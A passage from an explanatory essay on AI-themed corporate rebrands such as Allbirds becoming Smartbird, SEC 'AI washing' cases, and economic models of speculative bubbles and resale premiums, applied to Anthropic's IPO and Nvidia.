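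Allbirds made wool trainers that were once popular in Silicon Valley, and at its peak in 2021 it was worth about $4 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its brand and most of its other assets for $39 million, and it planned to dissolve. On 15 April it announced instead that it would rename itself NewBird AI, raise $50 million and rent out the specialised chips that run AI models. Wahba (2026) notes in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that it had never sold an AI product and had no experience of running data centres. Reuters reported in *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave* that its shares had risen 582% by the close, taking its market value from $21.7 million to almost $148 million.

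Myseum, a small social media company, had revenue of $550 for a full year. It announced that it had renamed itself Myseum.AI and would build AI into its messaging products. Its shares rose 129% the next day.

Allbirds changed its name again on 17 June, to Smartbird. It also appointed a former Amazon executive to run the business and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it had no customers or data centres yet (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). The shares jumped again, by more than 45% (Invezz, 2026, *Allbirds stock jumps 45% as company rebrands to Smartbird*).

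Neither company kept its gain.

| | Allbirds, now Smartbird | Myseum, now Myseum.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rise on the day | 582% | 129% |
| Price before the announcement | about $2.50 | about $1.66 |
| Highest price in the past year | $24.31 | $5.77 |
| Latest price | $1.06 (20 November 2026) | $0.80 (1 December 2026) |
| Change since before the announcement | −58% | −52% |

The latest prices come from Upstox's *Smartbird Share Price* (2026) and the quotation page *Myseum Inc (MYSE)*. The earlier prices are estimates. Allbirds rose by as much as 872% during its first day, so if $24.31 was that day's peak, the shares had cost about $2.50. For Myseum, Equibles' *MYSE · Myseum.AI, Inc* gives $3.81 as the highest closing price in the year to 20 October, and a 129% rise to that level would have started from $1.66. Both shares are now far below anything investors paid in the months before the new names,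 and this conclusion does not depend on the estimates. Myseum's lowest close in the year to October was $1.33, and Stock Analysis' *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)* gives $2.15 as the lowest price in the year to August.

Keenable reports that the Financial Times found at least 27 US-listed companies that had rebranded around AI since 2023. At its peak, their combined market value was $8.7 billion, or 106%, higher than in the week before the announcements. More than half of that gain later disappeared, and seven of the companies fell below their starting value.

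Measuring from the peak exaggerates both the rise and the loss in these figures, because any group of volatile shares will at some point stand well above where it started and later fall back. The total may also depend heavily on one company. Cipher Mining, a bitcoin miner, became Cipher Digital in February 2026, and its value rose by about 50% to almost $10 billion. If Cipher is among the 27, it made up around four-fifths of their combined value at the start. Twenty of the companies were still worth at least as much as before, although a rising market for anything connected with AI could have produced that result without a new name.

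### Who bought Allbirds

Reuters reports that $3.87 billion worth of Allbirds shares changed hands on 15 April, enough to buy the whole company 18 times over even at the day's highest price. The average buyer therefore held the shares for well under an hour. Buyers who planned to sell that quickly had little reason to care whether a former shoe company could run data centres.

This rules out believers as the main source of the trading, but it does not show that the rest were greater-fool buyers. Some may have bought because the price was going up, and some were computer programs. Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* quotes analysts at the investment bank William Blair, who blamed "a very shallow float, automated momentum and unchecked hype". The float is the portion of a company's shares available to trade, and when it is small, a modest rush of buyers can move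 the price a long way.

Small private investors were a minor part of it. They bought about $5.2 million of shares that day, according to the data firm Vanda Research, and sold about $950,000 the next day, when the price fell by more than a third to $10.91. They seem to have held most of the shares they bought as the price dropped.

Short sellers, who had bet against more than 16% of the float, also lost about $13.6 million on paper on the day of the jump, by the data firm Ortex's estimate. Someone who sold short at $2.50 and held until November would have made $1.44 a share before fees. But they would first have faced a loss of nearly $22 a share, and a lender or broker might well have forced them to close the position.

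### A new name as news about the business

Some of these price rises may be reasonable, because a company that changes its name usually changes its plans as well, and investors should react to a new plan. But Lamont finds the size of the jumps in Allbirds' and Myseum's share prices implausible, given how little new information the companies had released. Lamont does not doubt that they meant what they announced, and does not claim that their shares were overvalued afterwards.

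For Allbirds, the new information included $50 million of financing. The investor would receive notes convertible into shares in return, so to justify a $126 million rise in the value of the existing shares, the company had to turn the $50 million into a business worth about $176 million, or about $3.50 for each dollar it spent. It planned to buy chips that any company with cash can order, in an industry where its rivals spend billions.

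The previous section's argument about uncertainty could also apply to this very small company. Investors may have been paying for a small chance of something much bigger. CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, moved into renting out AI computing and went public in 2025 at a value of $23 billion. A chance of about 1 in 180 of matching that would be worth $126 million. The later fall in the shares doesn't refute this argument, since most long shots lose. But building a $23 billion computing company takes billions of dollars from new investors, who would then own most of it. If the old shareholders ended up with a tenth, they would have needed a chance of about 1 in 18, which is a lot to assume for a company with no customers and no relevant staff.

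Name confusion is stronger evidence against the rational reading, because the company announces no new business plan and a word in its name evidently moves the price by itself. Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery maker based in New Jersey, has no connection with the territory of Greenland. Yet its shares swung on political news about the territory in March 2025 and again in January 2026, when they rose 24% in one day. In late 2024, when investors became excited about quantum computing, shares soared in several companies that had "quantum" in their names but nothing to do with quantum computers.

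It is unclear how many of the buyers were confused. A trader who knows where Greenland Technologies is based might still buy it on the morning of a Greenland headline, expecting that others will not check. The price would rise either way, so only the buyers know what mistake, if any, they were making. The mutual fund results suggest that at least some buyers take labels at face value, so traders who know better have someone to sell to.

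### Why companies supply the label

If investors overpay for a feature, companies have a reason to acquire it. Economists call this *catering*. In a 2013 survey that Lamont quotes, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler describe name changes as some of its simplest and most colourful examples. A new name costs little and may associate a company with a group of overpriced shares, although names would be irrelevant in a market that worked perfectly.

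A higher share price lets a company raise more money from each new share it sells. Suppose a hypothetical company has ten million shares, each worth $10. It adopts a fashionable name, the price doubles to $20, and it sells five million new shares for $100 million. The company is now worth $200 million, its original $100 million plus the cash, or $13.33 for each of its fifteen million shares. When the fashion passes and the price falls to $13.33, the old shareholders are still about $33 million better off, at the expense of those who bought the new shares.

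So catering can benefit a company's existing owners even if the label is worth nothing and everyone eventually realises it. Allbirds did something similar. In the spring it reported substantial doubt that it could stay in business. By August it no longer reported that doubt, and it credited the sale of the shoe business, new convertible notes, newly issued shares, cost cuts and the AI strategy, according to Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*. Its share count has grown from roughly 8.7 million before the announcement to 12 million. The old shareholders have gained little so far, since the whole company, including the new money, was worth only $12.8 million in November, according to Morningstar's *Smartbird Inc Class A BIRD*.

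The practice is older than the internet. Lamont quotes Burton Malkiel's history of the "tronics boom" of 1959–62, when promoters sold shares in new companies whose names contained some garbled form of "electronics". American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, changed its name to Space-Tone before going public. Its shares started at $2 and reached $14 within a few weeks.

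If managers change company names to cater to investors, they should do it more often when investors reward it. The dotcom evidence fits this well, since companies added dotcom to their names when that raised share prices and removed it when removing it raised them. The AI evidence fits less well. Seventeen companies took AI names in 2025, when no large rewards were visible, so their managers either hoped for a reward they mostly didn't get or had ordinary business reasons.

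### What tiny companies imply about Nvidia

Lamont suggests that anyone who suspects a bubble in some kind of share ask whether companies are changing their names to be associated with it, and whether their share prices rise when they do. Both happened with internet shares in the late 1990s. Companies have been changing their names to be associated with AI since about 2025, but the clear examples of prices rising when they do are two very small companies in the same week.

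Very small companies have always had strange share prices, so we can't infer much from them about the largest companies. When Lamont wrote, Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion, about 32,000 times as much as Allbirds after its jump. Nvidia also has yearly revenue of $216 billion, so a name has much less effect on its share price.

Lamont still thinks the small companies are somewhat relevant. In 1999 the network-equipment maker Cisco was a large, real business, but it was overpriced because investors were overpaying for everything connected with the internet. The behaviour of obscure dotcom shares was a clue that this was happening. By the same reasoning, the jump in Allbirds shares is a small piece of evidence about what investors want, to be weighed alongside better evidence such as how many new shares companies are selling. In April 2026 Lamont doubted that the market as a whole was in a bubble.

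The inference is stronger for companies between these extremes. If a listed company has modest revenue and an AI plan that nobody can check yet, its share price depends far more on investors' taste than Nvidia's does. Such a company may also be large enough to matter to ordinary savers.

### False claims about AI

A company may legally take a fashionable name, and Allbirds was open about being new to AI. Regulators act when someone lies or trades on inside information. After Long Blockchain's shares rose, US securities regulators brought an insider trading case, and one defendant agreed to pay $75,000 without admitting or denying the allegations.

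*AI washing* means making false or inflated claims about a company's use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first two cases in March 2024, both against investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, paid $225,000 after telling the public for several years that it used clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, when it had no such system. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misdescribing its forecasts as the work of AI. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Neither had shares on a stock exchange, so the people at risk were clients choosing an adviser.

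A January 2025 case is more relevant to share prices because the company involved, Presto Automation, had traded on Nasdaq. Presto sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were helping with the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that the version it first installed belonged to another company. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's weak finances.

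In another case that April, US prosecutors criminally charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, accusing him of raising more than $40 million from investors by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

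## Paying extra for the chance to resell

A share in an AI company can cost more than any of its buyers thinks it is worth, even if nobody makes false claims about AI. This can happen when investors disagree openly about the company and those who think the price is too high cannot easily bet against it. Economists worked out why in the late 1970s.

### When pessimists cannot sell short

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that if pessimists can't sell a share short, the optimists set its price.

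Suppose 1,000 investors each have enough money for one share, and their valuations are spread evenly between $20 and $80. If there are 200 shares, the 200 most optimistic investors buy them, and the price settles at $68, the valuation of the least optimistic buyer. The other 800 investors think the shares are overpriced but have no way to bet against them. If each investor who thought the shares were overpriced could borrow one and sell it, the price would fall to $44. At that price, 600 investors would own the 200 original shares and another 400 sold short by the remaining investors.

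| Range of valuations | Number of shares | Price without short sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 to $80 | 60 | $76.40 |
| $20 to $80 | 200 | $68 |
| $20 to $80 | 500 | $50 |
| $40 to $60 | 200 | $56 |

The average valuation is $50 in every row, but the price rises when investors disagree more or when fewer shares are available. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, note that Miller expected overpricing in newly listed companies with short histories and exciting new products. That description fits many AI companies.

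A sensible optimist might wonder why 800 other people value the share at less. Lamont and Thaler cite a 1987 model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia in which investors know that short-sale limits keep pessimistic opinions out of the price. Because they allow for this, no share ends up overpriced. Miller's argument therefore works only if at least some investors stick to their own opinions.

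The evidence for Miller's argument is mixed. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found that shares on which analysts disagreed more earned higher returns, the opposite of what it predicts. But Lamont and Thaler cite research by Charles Jones and Lamont in which shares that were expensive to short had high prices and poor returns afterwards. The Jones and Lamont research is probably the better test, because disagreement should raise a price only where pessimists have trouble selling short.

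Every owner in Miller's market values the share at $68 or more, so they are all believers. Investors will pay more than their own valuations only if they have a chance to resell later.

### When optimists expect to change places

In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) added the chance to resell. They call investors' behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more than they would if they had to keep it forever. The extra money buys what later writers call a *resale option*, the chance to sell to someone who has become more optimistic than the owner.

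In their example, a share pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period. Money received one period from now is worth 75% as much as money received today. Two groups of investors have the same information but disagree about the chance that the next dividend will be 1.

| Last dividend | Chance according to group A | Chance according to group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Group B thinks dividends come in runs, while group A thinks one dividend makes another less likely. Each group is large and rich enough to buy every share, and nobody can sell short.

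Let V₀ be what the share is worth to an owner who keeps it for good when the last dividend was 0, and V₁ the same when it was 1. For group A,

V₀ = 0.75 × [½ × V₀ + ½ × (1 + V₁)]

V₁ = 0.75 × [⅔ × V₀ + ⅓ × (1 + V₁)]

The solution is V₀ = 1.33 and V₁ = 1.22. With group B's chances, the same equations give 1.45 and 1.91. B values the share more highly after either a 0 or a 1, so one might expect B always to own it and the price to equal B's value.

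At those prices, though, A can expect to profit by trading. A could buy after a 0, wait for the next dividend, collect it and then sell to B for 1.91. In A's opinion, the dividend has a chance of ½ of arriving next period, ¼ of first arriving the period after, and so on. The plan is worth

(½ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.75² + …) × (1 + 1.91) = 0.6 × 2.91 = 1.75

Competition among members of A therefore raises the price after a 0 to at least 1.75. B can now do better by buying after a 1, collecting dividends for as long as they continue, and selling to A for 1.75 when they stop. B values that plan at 2.03, so the price after a 1 also rises, which makes A's plan more valuable again.

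| Round of reasoning | Price after a 0 | Price after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (B keeps the share for good) | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.07 |
| Limit | 1.85 | 2.08 |

The exact limits are 24/13 and 27/13. (The original article prints the second as 2.04, which is a slip.) To check that these prices can last, compare what each group would pay after a 0 if it expects to sell at the market price one period later:

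- group A: 0.75 × [½ × 1.85 + ½ × (1 + 2.08)] = 1.85
- group B: 0.75 × [⅔ × 1.85 + ⅓ × (1 + 2.08)] = 1.69

Group A owns all the shares and expects exactly the required return. Group B thinks the price is too high and stays out. If the price were lower, members of Group A would outbid one another. If it were higher, Group A would want to sell but would find no buyer. After a 1, Group B owns all the shares and Group A stays out.

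| Last dividend | Value to A if kept | Value to B if kept | A would pay | B would pay | Market price | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.85 | A |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.08 | 2.08 | B |

The price is always above what either group thinks the dividends are worth, so this is a bubble even by Barlevy's strict test. After a dividend of 0, A pays 1.85 for a share that A would value at 1.33 without the right to sell, so the resale option makes up 28% of the price. After a dividend of 1, it makes up 8% of what B pays. Every share changes hands whenever the dividend changes.

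Each group buys expecting the other to be the greater fool, but they can't both be right about the chances. If A is right, B repeatedly pays 2.08 for something worth at most 1.69, however well B times the resale.

Unlike the bubble in the $60 share, which had to keep rising forever, this one doesn't need to grow and can exist in a share with a limited life. If only two dividends remain and the most recent one was 0, A would pay 0.73 for a share that is worth 0.61 to A if kept. With only one dividend left there is no premium, because the share will be worthless after that dividend is paid. The premium should therefore shrink as the end approaches.

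The bubble also doesn't require anyone to be misinformed about the other investors. A and B know each other's opinions, and both know that nobody would pay the market price for a share they had to keep. They pay it because each expects the other to be more eager to own it later.

Short selling would change the result. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles*, an online lecture, calculates the price if the more pessimistic group set it each period. This could happen if short sales were easy or if neither group could afford all the shares. The price would then be 1 after either dividend, less than either group thinks the share is worth. With the same opinions, the price can therefore be 1 or about 2, depending on who can trade. Harrison and Kreps expected a less extreme outcome because cautious investors limit the size of their bets. They thought speculation would survive some short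 selling but would be harder to see.

Their example relies on two strong assumptions about investors. A and B agree exactly on what the price will be after each dividend, which Harrison and Kreps call a "heroic assumption". Neither group ever revises its beliefs, either. Over the long run A expects a dividend in 43% of periods and B expects one in 57%, so after a few hundred periods at least one group would be able to see that it was wrong.

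### Why the disagreement lasts

Scheinkman and Xiong's *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2002, final version 2003) gives a reason why investors might keep disagreeing. The investors in the model are overconfident, meaning that they think their information is more accurate than it is. They all see the same news, but each group trusts a different source too much.

Suppose everyone starts by thinking that a share is worth $50. Then one analyst reports a value of $60 and another reports $40. Group A gives the first report a weight of 60%, and the second report and the old estimate 20% each, so its new estimate is $54. Group B reverses the weights of the two reports and arrives at $46. If the analysts swap estimates next month, B becomes the more optimistic group. New reports keep the groups disagreeing, even if neither is more optimistic on average.

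If trading is free, owners sell as soon as the other group's estimate passes their own. The buyers get the share and their own option to resell it. The gain from each sale is tiny, but the groups' estimates cross so often that the option is worth a lot. It is worth more when investors are more overconfident and when the company's prospects are more volatile, since both make opinions diverge further. The option's value also changes with the gap between the groups' estimates, which makes the share price more volatile than the company's prospects alone would.

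In this model, high prices, heavy trading and large price swings have a common cause, which makes the model easier to test than a theory that predicts only high prices. Scheinkman and Xiong cite a survey by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who found that internet companies never made up more than 6% of the value of the US stock market but accounted for as much as 20% of the money traded. Believers who had simply overestimated the internet would have had little reason to trade so much. But extrapolators might have, so we can't tell from heavy trading whether investors were extrapolating or buying a resale option.

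In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, a tax on trades would greatly reduce trading but would hardly reduce the bubble, because owners would wait for a larger gap in opinion and earn more from each sale. They estimate that a tax of a little over 1% would shrink the bubble by only about 10%. More information can make a bubble bigger, because it gives the groups more to disagree about. Scheinkman and Xiong suggest that companies might change their names partly for this reason, since a new name attracts analysts and reporters. If so, the price could rise even if no buyer misunderstood the name.

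### 3Com and Palm

To test these ideas, economists need a share whose value has a known limit. Lamont and Thaler found one in Palm, which made hand-held computers and belonged to the network-equipment company 3Com. In March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at a rate of about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. At the end of Palm's first day of trading,

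- Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97
- price of one 3Com share: $81.81
- implied value of everything else 3Com owned: $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16

Across all of 3Com's shares, this came to about −$22 billion. But the rest of 3Com was a profitable business, with more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

An investor who could borrow Palm shares could buy one 3Com share for $81.81 and sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for $144.97. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the investor could use them to repay the lender and keep the 3Com share, with $63 left over. The main risk was that 3Com would cancel the distribution. Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months.

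Palm shares were very hard to borrow. The Wall Street Journal reported that the brokers and institutions holding much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it to short sellers straight away. By July, borrowing Palm cost as much as 35% a year. Option prices also reflected the difficulty of shorting. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25. Pessimists could bet against it with a combination of options that paid the same as a short sale held until November, but they were willing to accept the equivalent of only $39.12 a share, 29% less than the stock price.

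More shares gradually became available to borrow. Short sales of Palm rose from 19% of the shares sold to the public to 45% a month later, and to 148% in mid-July. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short sales increased, the implied value of the rest of 3Com rose and eventually became positive. Miller's argument predicts this, because short sales add to the supply of shares, and the added shares go to less optimistic buyers.

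One defence of Palm's buyers is that they could earn high fees by lending their shares to short sellers. Lamont and Thaler answer that not everyone could do this. If a company issues 100 shares, investors must own exactly 100 that they are not lending out, however many times people borrow and resell them. Investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares that earned no fee, when they could have owned Palm more cheaply through 3Com.

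Lamont and Thaler argue that the difficulty of shorting explains why the wrong price lasted, but not why anyone paid it. Some buyers may not have known about the cheaper route. Others may have planned to sell within days, and Palm's shares did change hands about once a week on average. The case is also unusual. Of the 18 similar share sales they found between 1996 and 2000, only six clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company.

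### Worthless warrants in China

A few years later, investors in China traded put warrants that were worth almost nothing. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or near a set date. If the share's market price is above the strike price, the right is useless. Chinese share prices rose so much between 2005 and 2007 that most put warrants were almost sure to expire worthless, and anyone could see this by checking the share price. Chinese law banned short sales, though the Shanghai exchange let some brokers create extra warrants on a limited scale.

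Xiong and Yu (2009) studied 16 of these warrants in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*. They counted a warrant as worthless once a standard option-pricing formula valued it at less than 0.0005 yuan. After that point, the warrants traded for an average of 54 more days, at an average price of 1 yuan. On a typical day in this period, investors traded almost three times as many warrants as existed. They once traded about $7 billion of a single worthless warrant in one day.

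The formula might be wrong, so Xiong and Yu also worked out the most that a warrant could pay. Chinese exchanges did not let a share price fall by more than 10% a day. On 7 March 2008, shares in the liquor maker WuLiangYe closed at 50.61 yuan, with 18 trading days left until its warrant expired. Even if the shares fell 10% every day, they would end at 50.61 × 0.9¹⁸ = 7.60 yuan. The strike price was 7.89 yuan, so the warrant could pay at most 0.29 yuan. It closed that day at 0.54 yuan. The previous June it had closed at 8.15 yuan, more than it could have paid if the shares had fallen to zero.

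Xiong and Yu think buyers were paying for a resale option. The warrants' average price fell gradually, from about 1.4 yuan with 50 trading days left to 0.7 yuan with six days left and almost nothing at the end, as expected if buyers had fewer and fewer chances to resell. Prices were also higher for warrants with more trading and more volatility, and lower where more warrants were available. Other explanations fit less well. The warrants' prices hardly moved with the share prices, so they were no use as insurance against a fall. They did not offer a small chance of a large gain, as lottery tickets do. They also could not have had the kind of bubble that must grow forever, because they expired on a known date.

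The resale explanation also has a weakness. It depends on investors disagreeing about what an asset is worth, and investors who all know that a warrant will pay nothing don't disagree about that. Xiong and Yu suggest that some investors did not understand what they were buying and that others bought in order to sell to them. Pearson, Yang and Zhang, in *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, attribute the bubble to investors who had made money on earlier warrants and came back for more, which makes them closer to extrapolators than to greater-fool buyers. The warrants are excellent evidence that a price can stay above any possible fundamental value when nobody can sell short, but weaker evidence about what the buyers were thinking.

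### Small floats and large AI companies

An AI company's shares have no strike price to limit their value, but investors can at least check whether the conditions for a resale premium are present. One condition is a small supply of shares, and Anthropic sold only about 6% of its diluted share count when it listed, close to the 5% of Palm that 3Com had sold. The 6% includes 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought under their option. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. If this applied to all 2.9 billion of their options and share awards, it could have raised the proportion available to trade to about 8%.

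Some of those shares may also have been hard to borrow. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors. Lamont and Thaler explain that shares in small investors' accounts are harder to short because large institutions do most of the lending.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the close of the next day, they had fallen 21% to $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The fall would fit with a few very keen buyers having set the opening price. But newly listed shares often swing widely while traders look for a price, so two days of trading are weak evidence.

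Insiders still hold billions of Anthropic shares that they can't yet sell. Investors who expect more shares to come on the market should pay less today, because resellers will then need to find more optimists. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) includes this effect in a model of newly listed shares, where the value of the option to resell depends on how many shares investors expect to be on the market.

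It is less clear how hard it is to bet against Anthropic. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reports that short sales are increasing, so at least some pessimists can find shares to borrow. The borrowing fee would be more useful to know. Short sellers' total positions are public, but lenders agree fees privately, and Lamont and Thaler could find only scattered figures even for Palm. Limits on shorting can explain very little of Anthropic's price if borrowing its shares costs 1% a year, but they could explain a good deal if it costs 35%.

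The theory fits the largest AI companies much less well. The shares that Lamont and Thaler describe as hard to borrow belong to small companies, trade rarely or sit mostly in small investors' accounts. Nvidia's shares are the opposite in all three respects, and pessimists can also bet against the company with options. Harrison and Kreps also assume that the most optimistic group of investors can afford every share. At the first-day closing price, all the shares that Anthropic sold in its offering cost about $110 billion. All of Nvidia would have cost $4.8 trillion in April, and it's hard to imagine that the keenest optimists alone have that much to invest in one company, so the price must also attract people with more ordinary opinions.

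A resale premium could therefore explain part of Anthropic's opening price, but is unlikely to explain much of Nvidia's. Scheinkman and Xiong expect some premium to remain even with limited short selling, as long as owners can hope to sell to someone more optimistic. But if Nvidia is greatly overpriced, part of the explanation must be that informed investors could short it and choose not to.

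## When buying only to resell can make sense

An investor who thinks Nvidia's shares are overpriced can short them or stay away. Some hold the shares anyway, hoping to resell them for more. Economists have an old argument that this greater-fool strategy cannot work. Each buyer needs a later one, so if everyone knows that the chain must end, nobody should buy in the first place.

### Why the chain should unravel

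If a share will make one last payment of $50 on Friday evening and then cease to exist, nobody will pay more than $50 for it on Friday, because there will be no later buyer. On Thursday everyone can foresee Friday's price, so nobody will pay more than $50 then either (a day's interest is too small to matter). The same reasoning applies to Wednesday and each earlier day back to today. Tirole (1982) showed in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* that the argument still holds when traders have different private information about the company.

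The argument from a known last day also requires traders to be sure of one another's rationality. A trader on Thursday has to be sure that Friday's buyers are rational. A trader on Wednesday has to be sure that Thursday's buyers are sure of this, and each earlier day adds another layer. With a hundred days to go, the last date and everyone's rationality must be common knowledge or close to it. People in laboratory markets often overpay even when they all know the last date. Traders must also start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Harrison and Kreps's two groups start from different beliefs, which is why their share still carried a premium with two dividends left. Finally, trade must offer no other benefit, such as insurance against a loss elsewhere.

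Private information might seem to offer a way out, since a well-informed trader should be able to profit from a badly informed one. But Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that the badly informed trader should refuse to deal. Here is their example, recast as a $1 bet on a share. The bull wins if the share rises and the bear wins if it falls. One of five pieces of news has arrived, and both know these chances:

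| News | Chance of this news and a rise | Chance of this news and a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The bull cannot tell news 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The bear cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the news is 3, both want to bet. The bull knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a rise twice as likely as a fall. The bear knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a fall twice as likely as a rise.

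Now suppose each side considers why the other is willing to bet. The bear would refuse after news 1, when a rise is likely. So a bull who knows only that the news is 1 or 2, and finds the bear willing, should conclude that it is 2 and refuse. By the same reasoning, a bear who knows only that the news is 4 or 5 should refuse. A willing bear must therefore know that the news is 2 or 3, and the bull, who knows that it is 3 or 4, can conclude that it is 3. The odds are then even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn the bet down.

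A single step of this reasoning would not have stopped the bull and the bear from betting. If the bull considers only whether a naive bear would accept after news 3 or 4, the bull finds that the bear would accept after either, concludes that the bear's willingness reveals nothing, and goes ahead with the bet. Milgrom and Stokey showed more generally that risk-averse traders whose holdings already suit them, and who agree on how to interpret news, will never trade on private information alone.

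Investors trade billions of dollars of shares every day, so the premises can't all be true. Whether overpaying can make sense depends on which of them are false.

### Bubbles with no last day

Companies have no expiry date, so a backward argument has no Friday to start from. In 1982 Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a bubble that investors could hold knowingly in such a market. Each year it either collapses or survives, and while it survives it grows fast enough to pay its holders for the risk:

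growth while it survives = (1 + required return) ÷ (chance of survival) − 1

If investors require 5% a year and the chance of collapse is 10% a year, the bubble must grow by 1.05 / 0.9 − 1, or 16.7%, each year it survives. After ten years, a $10 bubble would have grown to about $47 if it had not collapsed, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Counting a collapse as zero, its average value would be $16.29, which is the 5% a year investors required, so the buyers were not making a mistake. Even after ten good years, the chance of collapse in the eleventh would still be 10%. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes versions in which that chance changes with the bubble's age or with the distance between price and value.

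This bubble grows by 5% a year on average, so it too could outgrow the economy. Tirole did not consider this decisive, because an economy can grow as fast as the interest rate or faster. His own objection applies even when nobody runs short of money.

In Tirole's example, a share pays $1 each period forever, and money is worth half as much if it arrives a period later, so the share is worth $1. Two traders sell it back and forth at $2, $3, $5, $9 and so on. Each price is fair to a buyer who resells after one period. A buyer who pays $2, for example, will then have a $1 dividend and $3 from selling the share, and that $4 is worth $2 at the time of purchase. The original owner can secure $2 by selling once and leaving the market, and the other trader can break even by buying once, selling once and leaving. They can't both do this, because their gains would total $2 and the share's dividends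 are worth only $1. One of them must end up stuck with the share, which Tirole compares to a hot potato.

A bubble can therefore last forever only if new buyers keep arriving. This is possible in a stock market, because new generations of savers enter it, but every buyer has to expect them to keep coming.

Diba and Grossman (1986) argue in *On the Inception of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices* that such a bubble can only start when a share first trades. A bubble can't be negative, because it would grow until the share's price fell below zero, which is impossible when owners can throw the share away. If a share has no bubble today, the average size of its bubble across next year's possible outcomes must also be zero, because zero grows to zero at any rate of return. Since none of those outcomes can be negative, they must all be zero. For the same reason, a bubble that has completely collapsed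 can't return. Anthropic's shares could have had a bubble from their first morning of trading. Nvidia listed in 1999, so any such bubble in its price today must date from then, even if it was once too small to notice.

The best direct evidence comes from property. In *No-Bubble Condition* (2016), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of freehold and leasehold homes in Britain and Singapore. A freeholder owns a home for ever, while a leaseholder's rights end on a fixed date, sometimes more than 700 years away. Rent that far off is worth almost nothing now. If its value today shrinks by 2% for each year of waiting, all the rent after year 700 makes up less than a millionth of the price. Because leases expire, only a freehold can have a bubble that never has to end, and that bubble would make it more expensive than a very long lease. The researchers found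 no difference in price, even at times when many people thought there was a housing bubble.

This is strong evidence against endless bubbles in those two housing markets, but it does not show that the homes were fairly priced. Buyers could have overpaid for both kinds, just as investors overpaid for Chinese warrants with only weeks to run. Shares may also differ from houses. In any case, people who buy an AI share to resell it rarely count on a chain of buyers that lasts for centuries. They expect the chain to end and plan to sell before it does.

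### When nobody knows who else knows

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains how buying only to resell can make sense. In its model, enthusiasts who believe in a "new economy" keep the price rising quickly. At some unknown date the company's prospects stop justifying the rise. Professional traders discover this one after another, and none of them knows whether they found out earlier or later than the others. The price holds until enough of them have sold, and then it drops to fundamental value. The bubble is certain to burst eventually, even if none of them sells.

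Each trader who has found out must decide when to leave. Another month in the market earns the extra growth if the price holds, but a crash wipes out the part of the price that is a bubble. Staying is worthwhile as long as

monthly chance of a crash × part of the price lost < extra monthly growth

Suppose the price rises 3% a month faster than a safe investment, and a crash would cut it by 36%. A trader should then stay invested while the monthly chance of a crash is below 3/36, or about 8.3%.

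That chance depends on what the other traders do. Suppose professionals discover the overpricing at a steady rate over 24 months, and the price crashes once half of them have sold. If each waits three months after finding out before selling, the crash comes 15 months after the overpricing began, because half of them take 12 months to find out and the last of that half sells three months later.

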